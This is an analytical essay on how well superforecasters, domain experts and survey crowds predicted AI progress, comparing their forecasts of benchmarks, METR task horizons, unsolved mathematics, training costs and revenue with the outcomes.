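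The tournament's design encouraged participants to learn from each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they went through four stages and could earn rewards both for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views on the long-term threats.

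By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test on long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

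| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each outcome was unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Scored as forecasts of yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' have 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The four outcomes are not independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved.

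The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even lower. Their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was only 55%. They made these forecasts in about July 2022, when many of them apparently did not know that Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Forecasts that started from a record of 7% were outdated almost as soon as people submitted them. Some superforecasters may have run out of time to check the latest results. The experts' first forecasts were higher, possibly only because more of them had heard about Minerva.

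The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts considerably before the final deadline, after learning of the Hypermind contest, where the result had been 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7%. One participant cited the contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The 9.3% in the table is their probability after this revision, so they still thought it unlikely that progress would continue at a similar speed.

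Over all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

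The experts' lead on AI did not carry over to the rest of the tournament. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, some involving weapons, or about quantities that changed slowly, so experts had little chance to use their knowledge. Both groups were too optimistic about progress in clean-energy technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. A general expectation of rapid technological change would have helped the experts on AI and hurt them on energy, so their better results on the four AI outcomes are not clear evidence that they understood AI better.

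### Whole sets of AI questions

The results so far cover a few benchmarks, most of them famous because models improved on them quickly. Two reviews of larger sets of questions found no general tendency to underestimate AI.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a tournament that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers on particular topics, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

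Prieto found the percentile of Metaculus' forecast at which each outcome fell, using the forecast at the moment the question closed. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100 if forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, and bunch towards 100 if forecasts are usually too low. Over all 69 questions, there was no statistically significant departure from an even spread.

Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the overall result. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that error could easily have been due to chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though less certain for the economic indicators.

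The forecasts were also not very accurate. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on Metaculus, where higher scores are better. An average of 0.70 means that forecasters typically gave the outcome about 1.6 times as much probability as a forecast that treats all values as equally likely. In the discussion under *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus researcher called the comparison unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site.

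The other review, Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021), covers a mostly earlier period. It examines 64 resolved AI questions, using the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Of the 16 questions about a quantity, AI progress was faster than the crowd expected in eight and slower in the other eight.

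Another 41 questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's median probabilities implied that about 17 would occur, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a number this low would have had a probability of about 2.5%. They probably weren't independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many at once. Dillon called the evidence of excessive optimism weak. Some forecasts were too high because nobody had tried to improve a score, or because researchers had met the technical requirement but had not submitted the work to a journal, as the rules required.

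Dillon's clearest finding was that the crowd was overconfident. Only two of the 16 quantities fell within its 50% interval, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would do this badly about once in 500 times. The two quantities inside the interval were both counts of papers published on a topic in a year, which are fairly easy to predict from past numbers.

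Two smaller sets gave similar results. Prieto also examined 34 resolved questions that Metaculus asked in late 2019 and early 2020, mostly to its best forecasters and to specialists in AI safety, and found no bias. *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) examined 22 questions from the same four categories as Prieto's and found that the crowd's accuracy and calibration were generally decent. In 2023, Metaculus reviewed 152 resolved AI questions. On yes-or-no questions the crowd had an average Brier score of 0.207, better than a constant 50% forecast, and it did better still on quantities. Neither score measures whether the crowd's forecasts were too high or too low.

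### Whether famous surprises exaggerate the shortfall

Collecting surprising cases will produce evidence of underestimation even if forecasters are unbiased. If a perfectly calibrated crowd answers 69 questions, about seven outcomes should fall above its 90th percentile and about seven below its 10th. People discuss the cases of unexpectedly fast progress because they are news, but few remember a year in which a benchmark hardly moved.

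Questions about when something will happen usually resolve only once it has happened, so those on which the crowd was too optimistic stay open. Counting only resolved questions can therefore make the crowd seem to have underestimated progress. Of 41 date questions in Dillon's data, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. Dillon also looked at the 11 questions that the crowd had considered at least 25% likely to resolve by then. Adding up the lowest probabilities consistent with the crowd's forecasts gives at least 5.75 expected resolutions, but only four had occurred. With the unresolved questions included, the evidence points weakly towards forecasts that were too optimistic.

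The four Hypermind benchmarks are a better test, because Steinhardt chose them before anyone knew the results. Forecasts were much too low on MATH, too low on MMLU, slightly too low on video recognition, and too high on images altered to fool the model. At least two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, which would happen about 5% of the time if the intervals were well calibrated and the errors independent. This suggests that the intervals were too narrow. However, the average shortfall over the four benchmarks depends very heavily on MATH.

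The persuasion tournament's average of 9.7% is more affected by selection because it covers four outcomes on which AI progress was faster than expected, while the resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress. The average fairly summarizes the forecasts on those four questions, but it does not show how well the superforecasters predicted AI progress overall.

Hypermind, Metaculus and the persuasion tournament all asked about MATH and MMLU, and some people took part in more than one of them. Minerva's jump in MATH scores in June 2022 directly affected the Hypermind contest and made the superforecasters' first MATH forecasts obsolete, so treating these as separate failures would count one unexpected model twice.

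In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Planned Obsolescence reports that the experts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but that AI advanced more slowly than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so a list of surprises based on these benchmarks comes from the part of AI that advanced fastest.

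Selection cannot fully explain the underestimates, because Prieto's benchmark questions were written in advance and forecasters underestimated progress on them too. Prieto was about 80% confident that this was a real bias in the forecasts so far. The tournament began before MATH existed, so the finding does not depend on that benchmark. The tournament's results also give a better idea of the usual size of the error. On one benchmark question, the crowd expected a score of about 57.4, almost no change from the existing record, and the result was 58.7. On an index of image-classification scores, the median forecast was about 115.5 and the result was 120.9.

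These are errors of 2% and 5%, but both outcomes were above the crowd's 95th percentile. In the first case, a new paper beat the record a month after the question closed. In the second, the crowd's early forecast was close to the final value but drifted down, presumably because months passed without progress. Benchmark records often stay flat for months and then jump when someone publishes a better method. Forecasters who take a quiet period as a sign that progress has stopped will usually guess slightly too low, and occasionally far too low, as with MATH.

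Famous surprises therefore give an exaggerated impression of how large the typical shortfall was and how far it extended beyond benchmarks, although forecasts of benchmark scores in this period did tend to be too low. The pooled result shows no bias because it combines these low forecasts with forecasts that were too high on other measures, such as the number of papers, so it is a poor guide to bias in benchmark forecasts.

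Timing could instead explain the difference between these results. Dillon's questions had all resolved by mid-2021, and most of Prieto's resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The persuasion tournament's questions resolved as late as 2025. If AI progress sped up in between, forecasters with the same habits would have looked unbiased in the earlier sets and too cautious in the later one. Prieto expected forecasters to learn from the early misses and become more optimistic. Later forecasts on newer benchmarks were closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

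## Surveys and panels on AI progress, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2024, forecasters knew that participants in earlier tournaments had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Two large projects have since tested whether forecasters still underestimate it. One surveyed volunteers who followed AI closely, and the other recruited established experts and superforecasters.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

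Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 forecasters found the survey mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, so the sample was self-selected. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that 73% had some experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

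In five questions, respondents predicted the best benchmark score at the end of 2025. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problems from Python software projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
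| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code the AI starts with and 1 is that of human experts. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. The other three errors are clearer when scores are converted to odds of success. Forecasters expected the odds to triple on Cybench, but the odds rose more than eightfold. On OSWorld, the odds rose about eightfold, compared with a forecast of 4.6-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected the odds to almost triple, but the odds rose by only two thirds.

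Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had ignored the trend and pointed to how hard the test was. Others thought companies would withhold high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected scores to climb quickly to a ceiling near 90%, because companies train their models to do well on it. Scores stopped short of that, although models had between them solved 87% of the problems Epoch AI tested.

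The OSWorld result is less certain because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks that stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

Participants could also give 80% intervals, and between 127 and 149 people did so on each benchmark. The result fell within 87% of these intervals on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters, whereas the crowds on earlier AI questions had been clearly overconfident.

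### Why these forecasts were closer

Expecting fast progress in general does not seem to explain the difference. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but Epoch AI found that they scored slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the forecasters expected rapid progress by most people's standards, so the comparison does not show how sceptics would have done.

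The questions were also easier to forecast than those about MATH in 2021. They covered only one year, the survey supplied recent results, and scores on most of the benchmarks had already started to rise, so forecasters could extrapolate from the rate of improvement.

Timing also helped the median forecast on FrontierMath. o3 came out during the survey and raised the best score from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was nearly perfect because it combined both groups.

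The survey's other questions had mixed results. Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median was 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. In the weapons category, many forecasters correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat but did not expect them to give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI links this to a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

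Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

A second edition of the survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasts are for the end of 2026, so nobody can score them yet.

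### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament of 2022, started a larger project in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, which is to survey experts and the public every month for three years. The panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. In the second survey, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

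The panel's early benchmark forecasts were much too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares his own and others' forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected 97% in 2030, and only 23% of the panel's experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of that year.

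The AI Digest forecasters had predicted 40% for a date one year earlier, and they answered about eight months before Todd did. Experts with longer careers and superforecasters with proven records thus forecast this benchmark less accurately than self-selected enthusiasts, despite having more recent information.

The panel also forecast scores on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

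A reader who commented on the institute's post noted that these percentages come from only 15 problems, and that the leading models had each solved one when the panel answered. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's 14% amounts to about two problems, and 53% would be eight. The commenter also pointed out that the earlier models together had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The median forecast was too low, but a few problems more or less would change the size of the error considerably.

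Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most, and that experts did better but were still too low. His evidence is mostly about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, and he chose which forecasts to compare. His claim that almost everyone was too low fits the AI Digest benchmark forecasts less well. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by the time he wrote.

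### Task length

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which has grown exponentially for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this length and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. For each AI model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is 80%, and its 50% horizon is defined the same way. A three-hour horizon therefore describes work that takes a person three hours, and the AI usually finishes it several times faster.

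When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Almost all the progress expected for the year had happened by then.

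The forecasts match what a forecaster would get by continuing METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon had doubled about every seven months, or 210 days. There are 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year, so the choice of doubling time makes a large difference:

| Assumed doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run average) | 3.5 hours |
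| 135 days (estimate for 2025) | 5.6 hours |
| 110 days (latest estimate, about 3.6 months) | 7.5 hours |

The median superforecaster's 3.5 hours implies almost exactly the old rate, and the median expert's 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of 216 days, though the panel may not have calculated its answers this way. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he thought he was on track.

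The panel expected even slower growth after 2026. The median forecast for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would be little more than one doubling in three to four years. Medians from two separate questions need not describe one consistent path, but these experts clearly expected a sharp slowdown. In the Swiss experiments on epidemics, people answered more accurately when asked for a date instead of a number, but asking for a date did not help the experts here.

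METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It gives no success rate for these tasks, so the working week is not directly comparable with the panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon. If that horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since 8 May, it reached about 11 hours by 20 November, more than the eight hours the median expert expected for 2030.

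The horizon changes over time, and measurements of it are uncertain. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Forecasts of the growth rate therefore have firmer evidence behind them than forecasts of a horizon in hours.

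The same proportional increase in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

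### The faster trend after 2024

Until recently, the long-run trend of about 3.3-fold growth a year was a reasonable forecast of task length. METR's 2025 paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but this rested on only six data points. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on METR's update in early 2026, reports that a larger set of tasks confirmed the faster trend, with tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

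The horizon still grew exponentially, but at a faster rate, so a line fitted to all the earlier data had too shallow a slope. Over one year, a forecast that used the old rate would be too low by a factor of three. Simple extrapolation and many human forecasts both failed because they relied mainly on data from before the change. One likely cause of the faster growth is reasoning models, which Epoch AI found improved two to three times as fast as other models.

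Good forecasters knew the trend might have changed and still gave the old one too much weight. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster one would last. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains how Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a similar choice for the 50% horizon. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for faster growth. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

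In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had appeared two and a half months after the previous record holder. Despite the wide interval, Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low, partly because the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

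*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace of growth would probably fall in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and that share cannot keep growing for ever. This is a plausible reason to damp the trend in a forecast, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

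Other forecasters had expected a speed-up too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time had shortened from 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, a much smaller change than he had considered possible.

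Growth may since have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the estimate is right, a forecaster who had corrected for the 2024 speed-up and then extrapolated would again be too low.

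### Unsolved mathematics

The largest known forecasting errors concern mathematical research. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which mathematicians had solved by 2025. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. He adds that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

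The panel expected AI to do this sooner than the researchers did. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The median forecasts of superforecasters and the public were similar. Experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

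Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within a year or a year and a half. They also pointed to AI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pessimists replied that gifted students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems can take up whole careers. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

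The resolution rules make the panel's forecasts hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a Millennium Prize Problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. This took seven years for the one problem already solved. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

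A solution from September 2026 cannot meet the two-year rule before autumn 2028, so the question for 2027 should resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% forecast will then get a nearly perfect Brier score even if the solution is correct. His forecast for 2030 has not resolved yet. The panel's 20% for that year was probably too low as a forecast of what AI could do, but some of its caution may have been about the rules, not about AI.

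The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set different conditions, requiring the AI to work without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Eighteen people forecast a median date of August 2035, with a 27% chance before 2030. Their median was nearly two decades earlier than the AI researchers', even though the researchers' question did not clearly require publication.

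### The panel's disputed scenario question

Another LEAP question was so complicated that its answers are hard to use. The panel read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress up to 2030, and the project's white paper reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030.

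The difference matters even for a forecaster who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it if it does not. The expected share is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under the survey's squared-error scoring, the best answer is 36%, although the expert believes the chance of rapid progress is only 23%. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would have been 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear which question the panelists were answering.

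The researchers corrected the white paper, and *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, now has the new wording too. They defended the design by arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" in 2030, but anyone can count the panelists' answers. They also said that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but proposed asking for the plain probability first and adding questions that evaluators can score.

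Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed the problem, also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was 2032. If panelists took the slow scenario as a starting point, it may have raised their answers.

The panel now expects AI to have a larger impact than it did in its first survey. Its eighth survey repeated a question from the first, asking 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters, who were more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, also expected AI to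 reach an eight-hour task horizon two years earlier than the experts did.

### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. It estimated a pace of progress for each quantity, where 1 means that the quantity moved exactly as fast as the scenario predicted. The combined pace was about 0.65, so progress that the scenario spreads over 12 months would take about 18.

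Their July 2026 update raised this figure to about 0.75. By October, Todd put it between 0.7 and 0.9 and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Much of the difference depends on how evaluators combine the numbers. Averaging the individual predictions directly, instead of grouping them by category first, would have given 0.75 in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure, although it made their scenario look better.

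The errors varied between measures. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score then was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached 500 billion dollars about four months later than in the scenario. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

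The scenario also overstated how much AI was speeding up AI research in 2025, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. The speed-up is hard to measure even afterwards. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made coding twice as fast in mid-2026. An Anthropic staff survey had suggested a factor of four, and he treated a METR study's 1.04 as close to a lower bound.

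*AI 2027* describes one path that its authors considered especially likely, rather than a median forecast, so its predictions should run ahead of events somewhat more often than medians would. Its error was smaller than the panel's on the one quantity where the two can be compared. The panel's medians for the 80% horizon implied a growth rate about half of METR's current estimate.

Benchmark trends may overstate how much useful work AI can do, so a forecaster can underestimate benchmark progress and still overestimate that work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% success, a projection of METR's task horizon from general AI test scores was 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. METR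 also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when its work is checked automatically.

Company leaders have mostly been too optimistic about dates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be more extreme than typical ones.

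When leaders' predictions came true late, the delay was usually a matter of months. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Hassabis forecast a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 12 to 18 months, and an apparent solution came after 20, from OpenAI instead of his own company. If mathematicians confirm it, the AI researchers' median forecast for the same kind of achievement will have been about 28 years too late.

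## Forecasts of computing power, AI revenue and clean-energy technology

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, but the cost of training an AI model, the revenue of AI companies and the output of a new energy technology have no fixed ceiling. Forecasters expected far too little spending on AI training and too little AI revenue, but far too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

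### The cost of the largest training run

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament (XPT) forecast how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*). Only five to seven AI specialists answered these questions, so the expert figures also include specialists in other threats to humanity.

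OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022, at an estimated cost of about $50 million, so the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed that October. OpenAI had not yet announced the model, however, and outsiders did not know its cost.

Training costs rose much further by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released early in 2025, cost about $400 million. This is 11 times the superforecasters' median forecast and almost seven times the experts'. The question included unreleased models, so a run that finished in 2024 qualifies.

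Both groups expected the largest training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023). Costs passed that range within three years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million.

The forecasts for 2024 and 2050 together imply a growth rate. Hadshar compared the forecasters' rates with the range that Epoch AI used to continue the past trend:

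| Source | Growth in spending per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (90% range) | 6.4% to 11% | 7 to 11 years |
| Experts (90% range) | 5.7% to 19.5% | 4 to 13 years |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation (80% range) | 34% to 91% | 1 to 2.4 years |

The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that spending would double every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million in 2050. Spending on Grok 4 passed that figure in 2025.

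The participants gave written reasons for forecasting slow growth. Many of the low forecasts were recent costs multiplied by a modest factor. Some participants thought the largest training runs had cost about $10 million for several years, and that companies such as Meta and Google were cutting back. Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. Others thought developers would run out of text to train on, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a model DeepMind published in 2022.

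In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. One team had a good reason to distrust extrapolation from this trend. It calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if the trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Within a few years the cost would also have exceeded the budgets of the biggest companies, so the trend had to end. A later analysis with more data, however, found a doubling time of about six months. Spending grows more slowly than computing power because chips get cheaper, but it could still grow several times faster than the forecasters expected.

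Discussion seems to have made the forecasts worse. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra's post, noted that the experts' forecasts of spending started much higher than the superforecasters'. After the groups exchanged arguments, the experts' forecasts fell, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. Another commenter blamed groupthink among superforecasters, based on an untested impression from talking to them.

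Hadshar entered the participants' forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will raise the world's economic output by more than 15% in a single year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input, and the 2024 spending figure had very little effect. The superforecasters did not accept the model's assumptions and, when asked directly, gave only a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070.

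### Forecasts of training costs that were too high

Cotra, who criticised the tournament's forecasts, overestimated the cost of the largest training run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) describes her 2020 forecast that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025. She lowered the probability in 2022, but in August 2023 she again wrote that the largest run would probably cross $1 billion by 2025. Her figure was about double Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, an error of one doubling, while the superforecasters' 2024 median was too low by three and a half doublings.

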